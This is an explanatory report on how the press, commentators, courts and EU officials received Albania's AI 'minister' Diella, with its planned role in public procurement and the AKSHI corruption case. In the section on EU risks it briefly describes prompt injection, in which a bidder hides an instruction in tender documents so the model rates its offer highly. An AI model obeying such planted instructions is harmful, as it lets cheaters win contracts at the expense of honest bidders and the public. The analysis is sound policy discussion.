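# How the World Received Diella, Albania's "AI Minister"

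## What Albania announced and how the press first reported it

Diella is an artificial-intelligence assistant that the Albanian government runs on e-Albania, its online portal for public services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave it a place in his cabinet and promised that it would rid public contracts of corruption. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world reported that Albania had made a computer program a minister. Foreign commentators and EU officials have since argued over how seriously to take the appointment.

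Diella was an online assistant before it had the title of minister. AKSHI, the state's National Agency for Information Society (which later faced a corruption investigation), put the first version online in January 2025. It was a text chatbot that answered questions and directed people to the right service on the portal. AKSHI built it with Microsoft and wrote the workflows and scripts that steer its answers. Microsoft's Azure cloud supplies OpenAI's large language models, which generate text from patterns learned from other text. A second version some months later added a voice and an animated avatar, a woman in the traditional dress of Zadrima in northern Albania. The actress Anila Bisha provided the face and voice under an agreement that ran to December 2025. The name Diella comes from the Albanian word for sun.

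None of this involved government purchasing. A tender is a competition in which firms bid for a public contract under published criteria. The officials who write the criteria can tailor them to one firm, and those who score the bids use judgement that outsiders can hardly check, so bribing or threatening a handful of officials can determine who receives a great deal of public money. Rama proposed to take the decision away from those officials.

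### The launch

Rama had mused over the summer about a digital minister, and even an AI prime minister, but few people expected anything to come of it so soon, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). On 11 September 2025 he presented his new cabinet to a Socialist Party assembly in Tirana, including Diella as a "servant of public procurement". He told the delegates that decisions on tenders would be "taken outside the ministries and passed into the hands of Diella", adding, "This is not science fiction, but the duty of Diella." He said tendering would become "100% incorruptible" and every public fund involved "100% legible". He also said the handover would be gradual, which many of the headlines left out. The bne IntelliNews report has no date for any stage.

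The legal step came the next day and was much more modest. President Bajram Begaj's decree no. 331 of 12 September appointed Rama prime minister, and its Article 2 also made him responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister of artificial intelligence, "Diella". Decree no. 333 of 15 September, which appointed the Council of Ministers, contained a similar clause. JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), an account of the later court case, gives the dates and substance of both. On that wording, the new responsibility was Rama's. When journalists asked Begaj on 12 September whether the arrangement broke the constitution, he avoided describing Diella's role as a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania’s prime minister appoints an AI-generated ‘minister’ to tackle corruption* (2025), a Canadian printing of a news-agency story.

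On 18 September Rama brought the avatar to parliament, where his party held 83 of the 140 seats. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) describes a three-minute address from two large screens. The script answered the constitutional objection with the claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", only of duties, accountability and service. Another line was "I am not here to replace people but to help them", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to move decisions out of the ministries. Rama's own claims now went beyond tenders. He told the deputies that Diella would "exert a decisive influence" on the speed of legislation as well as on corruption, according to *Albanian PM's presentation of AI 'minister' to MPs ends in chaos* (bne IntelliNews, 2025).

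Opposition deputies banged on their desks until the speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes, and the Democratic Party, the largest opposition group, asked for the session to be held again. Its deputies said that Diella was a way to hide graft, but Semini noted that they did not explain how the government would use it for that. The opposition deputy Flamur Noka came close to an explanation when he accused Rama of trying to "steal taxpayers' money without being held legally responsible", as quoted by bne IntelliNews. His accusation raises the question of who is liable if a program awards a contract corruptly.

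### The first reports

Reuters reported the story on the first day. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025) put no quotation marks around "minister" and opened by stating, in the agency's own voice, that the new minister would be "impervious to bribes, threats, or attempts to curry favour". It attributed to Rama the claim that Diella "will manage and award all public tenders". Another version, Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), quoted Rama calling Diella the first cabinet member not physically present.

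The Associated Press was more careful, and by 12 September the version of its story in CP24 gave readers most of what they needed to doubt the headlines elsewhere. The AP kept "minister" in quotation marks, did not claim a world first, and reported Rama as saying only that the bot would *help* ensure that tenders were "100 per cent free of corruption". The CP24 version also reported Begaj's reticence, legal experts' view that Diella's official status might need more work, and an objection from Gazmend Bardhi, who led the Democrats' parliamentary group. Bardhi considered the post unconstitutional and wrote that the prime minister's "buffoonery" could not become a legal act of the state.

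Those headlines varied. Jon Henley's report in the Guardian ran under "Albania puts AI-created 'minister' in charge of public procurement". Alice Taylor's report in Politico ran under "Albania appoints world's first virtual minister", which left out the quotation marks around "minister" and stated the "world's first" claim as fact. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) did the same and reported that the bot would award all public tenders. *Albania Appoints World’s First AI-Generated Minister to Fight Corruption* (2025), from India's public broadcaster News On AIR, went furthest, reporting that Diella was already taking every tender decision, without suggesting that the handover would be gradual.

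When Fortune published Semini's report on the parliamentary session, the text had "minister" in quotation marks, but the headline omitted them and the caption under the AFP photograph referred without qualification to "the world's first AI government minister". On 11 September, bne IntelliNews reported that Albania had become the first country to appoint such a minister. By 18 September, it was putting "minister" in quotation marks and attributing the claim of a world first to Rama.

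The charge of propaganda mostly appeared in that second wave. The Associated Press quoted Bardhi's "buffoonery" remark from the start, but the first bne IntelliNews report quoted no one from the opposition. After the speech in parliament, Bardhi called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" and a façade for theft, and foreign reports covered the accusation more fully.

Early coverage said little about how the system would judge a bid. The Associated Press repeated a line from AKSHI's website about up-to-date models and techniques that guarantee accuracy. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), from Akin Gump, an American law firm that tracks AI policy for clients, came closest to describing a task, with Diella "independently and objectively assessing each submission". That phrase describes a hoped-for result, but not what data the software would read, at what stage, against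 which criteria, or whether an official could overrule it. Success at guiding citizens to the right form is weak evidence that the software could rank bids for a road.

Outlets also disagreed about Diella's title. Associated Press' *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025), an early version of the agency's story, gave it as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence. Akin Gump gave it as Minister for Public Procurement. bne IntelliNews reported on 11 September that Diella was not a minister for artificial intelligence, but a week later reported that the government was billing it as minister of state for artificial intelligence. The most likely explanation is that Rama's speech described a job in procurement while the decrees used a title about AI, and reporters used whichever source they had.

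The two usage figures, neither of which includes any tenders, differ for a similar reason. Several reports credited Diella with about 36,600 documents and nearly 1,000 services. People obtained those documents through the portal with the assistant's help, but e-Albania's existing back-end software produced them. The Associated Press figure of about 1 million covers "digital inquiries and documents" together. If both figures are right and cover roughly the same months, documents make up less than four per cent of the million.

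### Whether Diella is a minister in law

Thirty-nine Democratic Party deputies challenged the two decrees in the Constitutional Court. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure, given the prime minister responsibilities not found in the constitution or any law, and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers. The Court took up the case on written submissions in May 2026, rejected it by a majority on 8 October, and published its reasoning on 9 November.

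The October announcement, which Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026) prints in full, begins with a general statement. The case is new, the judges wrote, and the use of AI cannot alter the constitutional order of public powers, responsibility and accountability. A technological tool can't create, expand, transfer or replace such powers. The judges then tested the complaint against three kinds of case that Article 131 of the constitution allows them to hear:

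- **Review of normative acts**, meaning general rules. The disputed wording affects Rama individually, the Court held. It creates no powers or structures by itself and lays down no general rule, so the Court could not review it on this basis.
- **Disputes over powers between branches of the state.** Whether such a dispute exists does not depend on what the institutions involved say about it. But these deputies could not bring one, because they were neither a party to the conflict nor its direct victims.
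- **Eligibility and appointment of constitutional officeholders**, ministers included. Whatever terms the decrees use, the Court found no officeholder here whose appointment it could check.

Only the finding about disputes between branches concerns standing, the right of these particular deputies to sue. The other two concern the Court's jurisdiction and required the judges to decide what the decrees do and what Diella is. According to extracts from the November reasoning in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the virtual minister is an AI program and not a natural person. It has no legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, property or legal liability. The Court called it an instrument for processing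 data in procurement and tender procedures. This legal description does not show how many tenders the software has been used in.

The deputies complained that a program cannot be a minister, and the Court used the same premise to answer that there was no minister to complain about. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the clauses as unconstitutional.

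News outlets reported the ruling in opposite ways. The Veritas headline translates as "Diella stays in the government", and *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) likewise stressed that the decrees remain in force. JavaNews.al led with the words "not an official, but an AI platform". The public broadcaster's headline for *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (Aleksi, 2026) added that creating the platform is within the prime minister's powers. That sounds like a win for Rama on the merits, but it fits poorly with an October text in which the Court found no basis for examining the complaint.

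So "world's first AI minister" is inaccurate under Albanian law. Albania has a prime minister with an extra responsibility and a program with a cabinet title. Being the first government to give a program such a title may still be a real distinction, but it's a much smaller one. Rama's party could not easily have amended the constitution to let a program be a minister, because an amendment takes 93 votes, ten more than the party had.

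The general statement about powers matters more than the argument over the title. Awarding a public contract exercises public power. If such power cannot be transferred to a tool, then tender decisions cannot legally pass "into the hands of Diella", and some official or institution must still make the award and answer for it. That partly answers Noka's complaint, but it leaves open how far an official may rely on the software's assessment before the signature becomes a formality.

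Rama had moved to much the same position two weeks before the ruling. Speaking to the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, he presented Albania as the first country to bring an AI "instrument" into the structure of government, and said the aim had not been to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. "No machine carries democratic legitimacy, no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility," he said, in a translation from the Albanian text in Zëri's *Rama* (2026). He added that every decision affecting the public must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account. A year earlier he had wanted tender decisions taken out of the ministries altogether. The decree of 12 September 2025 had made him answerable for Diella, so his position at the UN was consistent with the law, though not with his earlier speeches. Zëri's report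 of the UN address, which came from the state news agency, still called Diella the minister of artificial intelligence.

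## Publicity stunt or reform: the argument among foreign commentators

Albanian law still requires a person to award each public contract, so foreign commentators argued over what Diella could add. Some saw a worthwhile attempt to clean up a purchasing system that had stayed corrupt despite earlier reforms. Others saw a publicity stunt for foreign media, and a more worried group thought the software could make corruption harder to find even if it worked as Rama promised. They disagreed partly about Rama's motives, which outsiders could only guess at, and partly about facts: whether Diella decides anything in a tender, who answers for its errors, and who controls its data and rules.

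### What supporters and critics argued

Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in law and the Western Balkans at King's College London, defended the attempt. In a Euronews report, *Can Edi Rama’s AI minister propel Albania on path to EU membership?*, Jones quotes him as saying that international bodies have successfully tested AI for making procurement more transparent and finding irregularities. "If the old methods aren't working, it's time for new ones," he added.

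Rama argued that Diella had no relatives to favour. *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025), an AFP story printed by Arab News, quotes him as saying that Diella "has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania". The serious argument behind the joke is that a program that applied the same published criteria to every bid, and logged each step, would give officials fewer chances to take bribes and auditors more records to check. To be an improvement, it would only have to be harder to corrupt than a committee whose members have relatives in the construction business.

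The tests Hoxhaj described look for irregularities, though, so his evidence supports only a red-flag system, software that marks suspicious tenders for officials to examine. A false alarm from such a system mostly wastes an inspector's time, whereas an honest firm can lose a contract because of a wrong ranking. Hoxhaj also argued that Diella signals how seriously Albania takes corruption, and the European Parliament's rapporteur on Albania valued it for much the same reason. But a government could send that signal even if it wanted only publicity.

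Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, thought the purpose was publicity. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes him as saying that Rama had created "a second center of attention", so that the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or programme. The desk-banging of 18 September fits that description.

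A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that the avatar in folk costume evoked pride among many abroad in a modern and confident Albania, while people in rural areas with poor internet access found the experiment remote from their lives. It used the phrase "avatar democracy", borrowed from The Loop, the blog of the European Consortium for Political Research, to describe a simulation in which accountability becomes a performance. That criticism applies to both the chatbot and Diella's role in tenders. The point about internet access applies much less to tenders, since a villager who has never opened e-Albania would still gain from an honestly awarded road contract.

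AFP's reporters had a more mundane reason for doubt: Rama's record. He had announced a ban on TikTok, but the app remained easy to use in Albania. He had also announced a sovereign state for the Bektashi, a Muslim order, modelled on the Vatican, but a year later there was little public progress. Camps for migrants whom Italy intercepts at sea had opened but held only a few dozen men. In September 2025, this record was a good reason to doubt that public purchasing would change quickly, though it was not evidence about the software.

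Two later episodes, neither about tenders, also drew foreign attention. In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant with 83 digital assistants", one for each deputy of his party, to follow parliamentary sessions, according to ODINT's *Parliament Wide Open*, an online investigation of Albanian government systems. Then the actress Anila Bisha sued the government over the use of her face and voice. According to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, she says she never consented to their use for the virtual minister. The government denies misusing her likeness. Bisha had an agreement covering the e-Albania assistant, and the case probably depends on whether it also covered a cabinet member.

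The most pessimistic commentators took the software more seriously than those who called it theatre. *Albania's AI Minister dilemma*, an essay from the Balkans in Europe Policy Advisory Group (BiEPAG) blog published by European Western Balkans, starts from the premise that Rama's party has captured nearly all state institutions and therefore controls the data. A model that learns from past awards could reproduce past favouritism, or someone could deliberately tilt it towards favoured firms. With no independent auditor to notice the bias, the government could present the result as mathematically determined, and if someone did notice, it could blame an "algorithmic glitch". Corruption would become harder to detect, and patronage networks would run more efficiently.

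Lutfi Dervishi, an Albanian political scientist, made the same argument to AFP. He said that if a corrupt system supplies manipulated data, or filters out what the software must not see, "Diella will merely legitimize old corruption with new software." AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions, wrote that the software "opens the gates to corruption on a new scale".

The BiEPAG essay also calls Diella "Rama's personal doll", a propaganda tool. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the essay's main warning, that Diella could make rigged tenders look objective. Diella can do that only if it has a role in tenders, although the fuss about it can distract people from the rigging even if it has none.

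### Whether Diella decides anything in a tender

No tender evaluated by Diella is publicly known, and there is no published scoring method or independent audit. There are only announcements, most of them about what Diella will do.

Rama promised to use AI in procurement before Diella became a minister. In spring 2025, Tirfax News reported his forecast that AI would power 95 per cent of the procurement process by 2026, using a system built with Microsoft that would be fully operational by the end of that year. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. "Right now, Diella is just a chatbot, not an autonomous system," Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told the broadcaster.

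In January 2026, Jakes reported in the New York Times that Diella would soon be able to summarise bids and assess which bidder was best qualified (*Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a reprint partly in Albanian translation). By August it still had no such role. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Diella would "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had not yet fully explained how.

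Rama has sometimes claimed much more. In an undated speech on the Albanian Council of Ministers website, he said that moving the entire process to AI was at an "advanced stage" and that a very high percentage of the workflow already ran without human intervention. That could be true of clerical steps such as publishing notices and collecting documents, which e-procurement systems elsewhere automate without any AI. His claim therefore doesn't establish who scores the bids.

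On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. According to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every link in the process while humans continue to make the decisions. The public broadcaster reported that day that a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella in procurement (Kokonozi 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). In an undated statement, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said she aimed to bring AI into procurement "by autumn of next year" (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). The target is autumn 2027 if she was speaking in 2026, or autumn 2026, which has just passed, if she was speaking in late 2025. In either case, she was describing AI in procurement as still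 to come.

In one contrary assessment, cited by Jakes, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that the AI minister had made the government's procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. It is hard to see what they could have measured, since the New York Times still described the bid-assessment function as forthcoming a month later. The newspaper's explanation that nobody can measure Diella's effect, because its purpose is to prevent corruption and not to detect it, isn't convincing either. An analyst could compare the share of tenders with a single bidder, or the number of successful appeals, before and after the bid-assessment software comes into use, but it isn't in use yet.

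Supporters can fairly point to a benefit in online services. Jakes credits Diella with helping citizens apply for them, which removes the old opportunities for bribery over documents and appointments. Most of this benefit probably comes from the e-Albania portal itself.

### Errors, data and rules

Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that a minister answers to citizens, which an algorithm cannot do. The Lowy commentary quoted a joke on the same theme: "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." Hazizaj also said that Albania's laws on personal data and the civil service address the matter only marginally and do not define how AI may operate or who is legally accountable for what it does.

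The decree answers much of this objection in law because it makes Rama responsible for running Diella, so a minister who blamed a glitch would be blaming a tool for which Rama is responsible.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French computer scientist and philosopher, told AFP he worried that a machine offering the "right" answer would prevent any deliberation. The decree does not solve this problem. An official may keep the legal power to overrule a ranking but never use it, because departing from a supposedly incorruptible score looks suspicious and following it is safe. A losing bidder would then need to know what information the software used, how it ranked the offers, and how often officials depart from its advice. No bidder is yet known to have tested any of this in an appeal.

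The critics have the stronger position on data and rules, mainly because the government has disclosed so little. DW reported in October 2025 that the government had given no details of the training data, the code or the human supervision. Semanaj complained that nobody outside knew what data Diella relied on or who was responsible for maintaining it. Such a system can make mistakes even with honest data. Erjon Curraj, an expert in digital transformation and cybersecurity, warned in the AFP report that Diella might misread documents, wrongly flag a supplier or miss signs of collusion.

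The government replies that Diella's decisions will be auditable. That is useful, but it means only that there will be records someone could check. It doesn't settle who may see them, and an audit by the agency that built the system would not reassure Dervishi. That agency reports directly to Rama, as Anliker noted in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a Swiss newspaper. Clotilde Bômont of the European Union Institute for Security Studies, speaking to Euronews, also asked whether Microsoft or the US government could gain access to data on an American company's cloud.

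### The AKSHI investigation

On 16 December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, made public a large operation against an alleged criminal network inside AKSHI. It led to restrictive measures against eight people, Tirana Times (2025) reported, including house arrest for the agency's director general, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi. Prosecutors suspected both of belonging to a structured group that systematically manipulated public purchasing. (The case has no connection with a false bribery story that pro-Kremlin sites had spread some weeks earlier, which Tirana Times treated separately.)

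Foreign reporters, who in September had asked whether a program could be a minister, almost immediately began asking about the people who had made it. The New York Times centered its January report on the irony that the leaders of the agency behind an anti-corruption avatar were accused of rigging tenders. Koha, a Kosovo newspaper, put the same contrast in the headline of its version. Rama told the New York Times that he would wait and see.

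Hoxhaj acknowledged the scepticism but didn't abandon his view. He told Jakes that the government had not interfered in the investigation, and that the exposure of the officials showed it accepted corruption as a problem. Sula (2026) reached the harshest verdict on the same facts in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for a petty embezzlement scheme. Nothing that prosecutors have made public supports this claim about intent, and an official with stolen money to hide would have had good reason not to draw so much attention to AKSHI. By April 2026 some of the criticism had broadened from the scandal to oversight of the state's AI in general. Hasanaliaj (2026), for example, asks in *Albania’s AI Turn* who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions.

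The more lurid details reached an English-speaking audience in August 2026, when the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published its investigation. IntelliNews' summary describes alleged kickbacks that included cash in wine boxes, and an order to seize more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. They had charged the director, her deputy and two technology company owners, but had indicted no one as of that report. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

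Headlines tended to omit that last fact. The Spanish news service EFE marked Diella's first year in September 2026 with a story about the irony of the investigation. ABC Color's version, *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), correctly reported in its opening that the agency was under investigation, but its headline had the scandal "splashing" Diella. The Uruguayan version, Pérez (2026), *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, went further, with a headline in which the minister herself "ends up" caught in a bid-rigging plot. ODINT wrote that the agency "was itself a criminal enterprise", although no court had convicted it.

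The case has since grown. Police arrested the businessman Ergys Agasi in the coastal city of Durrës on 26 August. Prosecutors regard him and Ermal Beqiraj, whom French authorities had arrested in July, as central figures in the group. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, and that an appeals court later overturned part of the seizures. The widely repeated figure of €40 million therefore overstates what remains frozen. In November, Albanian Daily News reported that a former head of the state intelligence service faced further charges of corruption and money laundering. Investigators suspect that companies linked to Agasi paid for information and support through firms in Germany. The investigation was still open on 10 November, and the allegations remain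 unproven.

### What the scandal shows about the software

It does not show that Diella rigged a tender or that anyone rigged the purchase of Diella. It also isn't a failure of the software in any ordinary sense, because there's no sign that Diella had a part in AKSHI's purchasing.

The allegations matter more for Rama's theory of corruption, which assumed that the weak point was the official who evaluates the bids. Prosecutors describe a scheme that went well beyond evaluation, with inflated tender values, winners chosen in advance, and threats and violence against competitors who complained. Software that scores bids can compare only the offers submitted. It would not detect that a rival had stayed away out of fear, and it would apply an inflated price ceiling just as it would a fair one. Some of the AKSHI contracts also went through procedures that the state classifies as secret, where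 outside checks are weakest. A red-flag system might have flagged a series of withdrawn appeals, but someone independent of AKSHI would have had to read the alert.

Dervishi and the BiEPAG essay had described a hypothetical risk that dishonest people would control the data and filters. The case makes that risk much more concrete. Prosecutors now accuse the two most senior officials of AKSHI, the agency that controls Diella, of fixing tenders for a criminal group. If the accusation is true, people with a motive to tilt an evaluation system and the access to do it were in charge of AKSHI while it was developing one. There is no evidence that they tilted the system, and the house arrests came before any known use of Diella in tenders.

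The same case also counts against the BiEPAG essay's description of a state with almost no working checks, since the prosecution office, SPAK, put the heads of the prime minister's own technology agency under house arrest. Hoxhaj is right that the exposure is a good sign, but most of the credit belongs to SPAK. Its prosecutors examined telephones and traced bank transfers, and nothing suggests that they needed Diella's help.

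The centralised model of November 2026 could change who is in control. It gives ministries a specialised central purchasing body, advised by UNOPS, the United Nations agency for procurement and project services. Bringing in people from outside AKSHI would answer some of the criticism, as long as they can inspect the software's inputs and rules.

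## What EU officials and analysts said

The European Union has more influence over Albanian procurement than any commentator does, because Albania wants to join it. Albania applied in 2009, became a candidate in 2014 and began accession talks in July 2022. The talks cover 33 chapters, the policy areas in which a candidate must adopt and apply EU law. By October 2026 Albania had opened all of them and provisionally closed four, according to the Council of the EU's *Albania* (2026). The government wants to close the other 29 by the end of 2027 and to join by 2030. Euronews' *EU Commission poised to back Albania's 2027 accession deadline* (2026) reported in September that the European Commission, the EU's executive, would support the 2027 date in a roadmap of the reforms Albania must finish first. The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026) reported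 that the Commission proposed an accession roadmap in November.

Public procurement has its own chapter in the EU accession talks. It belongs to the "fundamentals", a group of chapters that also covers the courts and corruption and that the EU opens first and closes last. Convincingly cleaning up tenders would therefore help Rama in the talks, and he argued in 2025 that Diella would speed up accession.

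### The enlargement reports

Every year the Commission grades each candidate on how prepared it is in each chapter and how much progress it has made since the last report. According to the 2024 report on Albania, which Jones quotes, "corruption remains a serious concern" and public procurement is among the most "vulnerable sectors". That report came out before AKSHI put the chatbot online, so it could not have mentioned Diella.

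The wording changed little a year later. The European Commission's *Albania 2025 Report* (2025) found that corruption "remained widespread across vulnerable sectors" and that the bodies meant to prevent it still had "a limited impact". It rated Albania "moderately prepared", the middle of five grades, in both procurement and the fight against corruption. It reported "some progress" against corruption but only "limited progress" in aligning procurement law with the EU's.

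The main findings and chapter summaries of the Commission's report do not mention Diella. The reporting period ended on 1 September 2025, ten days before Rama presented his cabinet, but the Commission still noted that a new government had taken office and called the creation of an environment portfolio "a welcome development". It could have mentioned the virtual minister too. Officials may have thought there was nothing to assess yet, which would have been a fair judgement.

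The Commission's 2026 report, published on 4 November, was the first to cover a period in which Diella held its title. Albania moved up in 20 of the 33 chapters, according to European Western Balkans' *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate* (2026). The article converted the Commission's grades into numbers from 1 to 5 and found that Albania's average had risen from 2.8 to 3.31. The news site Zyrtare.net reported in *Detajet e Progres-Raportit të KE për Shqipërinë* (2026) that Albania had met the interim benchmarks on the fundamentals.

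The headline of Kokonozi's (2026) article for the public broadcaster, *Progres-raporti 2026/ BE vlerëson përparimin e Shqipërisë në negociata*, included a call to strengthen the fight against corruption. The EU's ambassador, Sofia Moreira de Sousa, who handed Rama the progress report, said the country had moved forward but corruption remained a challenge, according to 24 ore's *Progres-raporti i KE për Shqipërinë, ambasadorja e BE-së* (2026). The short account in European Western Balkans does not mention Diella, though the full report might.

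Most of the procurement changes the Commission wants are outside Diella's reach. Its 2025 recommendations concern concessions and public-private partnerships, defence purchases, and agreements with other governments that affect procurement, all areas where contracts often escape ordinary competition. Euronews Albania's *EU Report*, which appears to cover the same document, cites a provision that lets central institutions negotiate international consultancy agreements in "areas of strategic interest". Software that compares bids is no use when the state negotiates with one partner, so much of the procurement chapter would remain unfinished even if Diella worked perfectly.

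According to Euronews Albania, the report also credits Albania with significant improvements in transparency and the use of open procedures. Transparency International EU's *2025 Rule of Law Brief Albania* (2026), from the anti-corruption organisation's Brussels office, states that public procurement lacks transparency. Both could be right if ordinary tenders have become easier to follow but negotiated deals have not.

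### Schieder and von der Leyen

The warmest praise for Diella in Brussels came from Andreas Schieder, an Austrian social democrat and the European Parliament's rapporteur on Albania, the member who drafts its position on the country. Just back from a visit in September 2025, he told Euronews that Diella had come up "very intensely" in his talks there. He said it was about "changing the perception of public administration and public procurement" and sent "a strong signal to foreign investors" that Albania wanted fairer and more accountable processes. He added that he had criticisms and doubts, "but the drive to fight corruption outweighs them."

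The economic argument for this is reasonable. Honest firms that expect a rigged tender don't bid, and their absence makes rigging easier, so a change in perception could bring in real competition. That competition would not last long if those firms then lost to the same well-connected rivals as before. So far perceptions have worsened, with Albania falling from 80th to 91st place in Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index for 2025. This is weak evidence about Diella, because the index combines surveys on corruption in general and Diella held its title for less than four months of that year.

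Schieder didn't carry his enthusiasm into the Parliament's official texts. The European Parliament's *Draft report on the 2025 Commission report on Albania* (2026), which he wrote in February, does not mention Diella. The resolution that the full Parliament adopted on 17 June, the European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Albania* (2026), mentions neither Diella nor AI. He may still have thought what he told Euronews, since a remark about signals to investors belongs more naturally in an interview than in a resolution about laws and institutions.

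The Parliament's February draft had no specific demand on procurement. By June, members had added a call for "independent audits and full transparency in public procurement procedures" and for stronger parliamentary oversight. They had also put procurement first on a list of sectors at high risk of corruption. Neither text mentions the investigation of AKSHI, so it is unclear whether that case prompted the additions. Critics of Diella had been asking for independent audits, and the Parliament now wants them for all public procurement, whether or not it involves AI.

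Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke at an investment forum in Tirana in October 2025. According to the EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's research agency for foreign and security policy, she praised Albania as one of the EU's most dependable partners and presented AI as a key pillar for bringing the region into the single market (EUISS, 2025). The institute linked her remarks to Diella but did not report that she mentioned the virtual minister, so its account gives no basis for treating the speech as an endorsement.

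She also described the EU's network of "AI Factories", centres that help European start-ups develop and train their own models. The first two Western Balkan branches were to go to North Macedonia and Serbia, not Albania.

### Three risks and a remedy

EUISS advises on policy but does not speak for the Commission. It saw in Diella both a bold attempt to look modern and European and "a degree of political showmanship". It also pointed to a lesser-known use of AI that bears more directly on accession. In 2023 AKSHI launched a €2.6 million tender for software to help transpose EU law, and Rama struck a deal with Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, to use ChatGPT to translate and incorporate thousands of pages of it. This task is more modest, and it is safer because a lawyer can check the result against the original text.

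The institute's main worry about Diella was legitimacy. The government had promised human supervision and said elected officials would formally make the decisions. EUISS replied that the software would still sort, prioritise and frame the information those officials see, through countless "micro-decisions" that no politician oversees. For example, a summary of ten bids for a road might open with one firm's late delivery on an earlier job but omit a rival's. An official who then picked the rival would be legally responsible for a decision that the software had largely determined. EUISS asked whether anyone could trace such choices afterwards. It thought a virtual minister might further damage public trust in a country where 75 per cent of citizens distrust political parties and 60 per cent distrust parliament.

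The publicity around Diella's ministerial title made it a more attractive target for cyberattacks, although EUISS thought its autonomy limited and its purpose largely symbolic. Attackers could use stolen passwords, or use the assistant to get into the government systems connected to it. They could also try prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model treats as an instruction. This would give bidders a new way to cheat without bribing anyone, since a bidder could hide an instruction in its tender documents to rate its offer highly.

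The third risk is **dependence on American technology**, at a time when the EU is trying to reduce its own. Clotilde Bômont, the EUISS analyst, told Euronews that technical safeguards could not entirely remove the problem of American access to Albanian data, because "two jurisdictions are effectively in competition here". The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. European data-protection law restricts such transfers, and the Commission reported in 2025 that Albania had adopted a personal data law fully in line with the EU's. Microsoft could therefore face an American order to hand over data that Albanian law requires it to protect.

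Bômont also said that "an algorithm always includes biases", because the society and industry that produce a model influence its results. That is true of any supplier's model, including a European one. Albania's dependence on American cloud services looks like a fairly weak obstacle to accession, because EU governments buy them too. It is a stronger argument for keeping sensitive bid data off those services.

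EUISS recommended better data protection, less reliance on foreign suppliers and more investment in digital skills. For risky uses, including procurement, it wanted a human to sign off every time.

AKSHI's plans already included something like this. *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, an article in MIR Online, a Canadian student journal of international affairs, reports that Enio Kaso, the agency's director of AI, described four stages at which the system would work. It would draft contract terms, specify who is eligible to bid, set price limits and verify documents, with human experts approving each step. Choosing the winner is not one of these stages, but they can still determine who wins.

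Human sign-off is sensible, but it undercuts Rama's original promise to take tenders away from officials. If an official can overrule the software, a bribe to that official may still work. The best compromise is probably to let officials overrule it but make them publish their reasons, so that a losing bidder or an auditor can challenge those reasons. EUISS called for "robust" oversight without saying how to achieve it.

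### The EU AI Act

In a brief reply to the Albanian fact-checking outlet Faktoje, a Commission spokesperson encouraged Albania to comply with the EU AI Act, according to the BiEPAG essay in European Western Balkans. The essay adds that failure to comply could jeopardise accession, but it does not clearly attribute that warning to the spokesperson. As the essay recounts it, the reply neither endorsed nor condemned Diella, but restated the Commission's expectation that every candidate adopt EU law.

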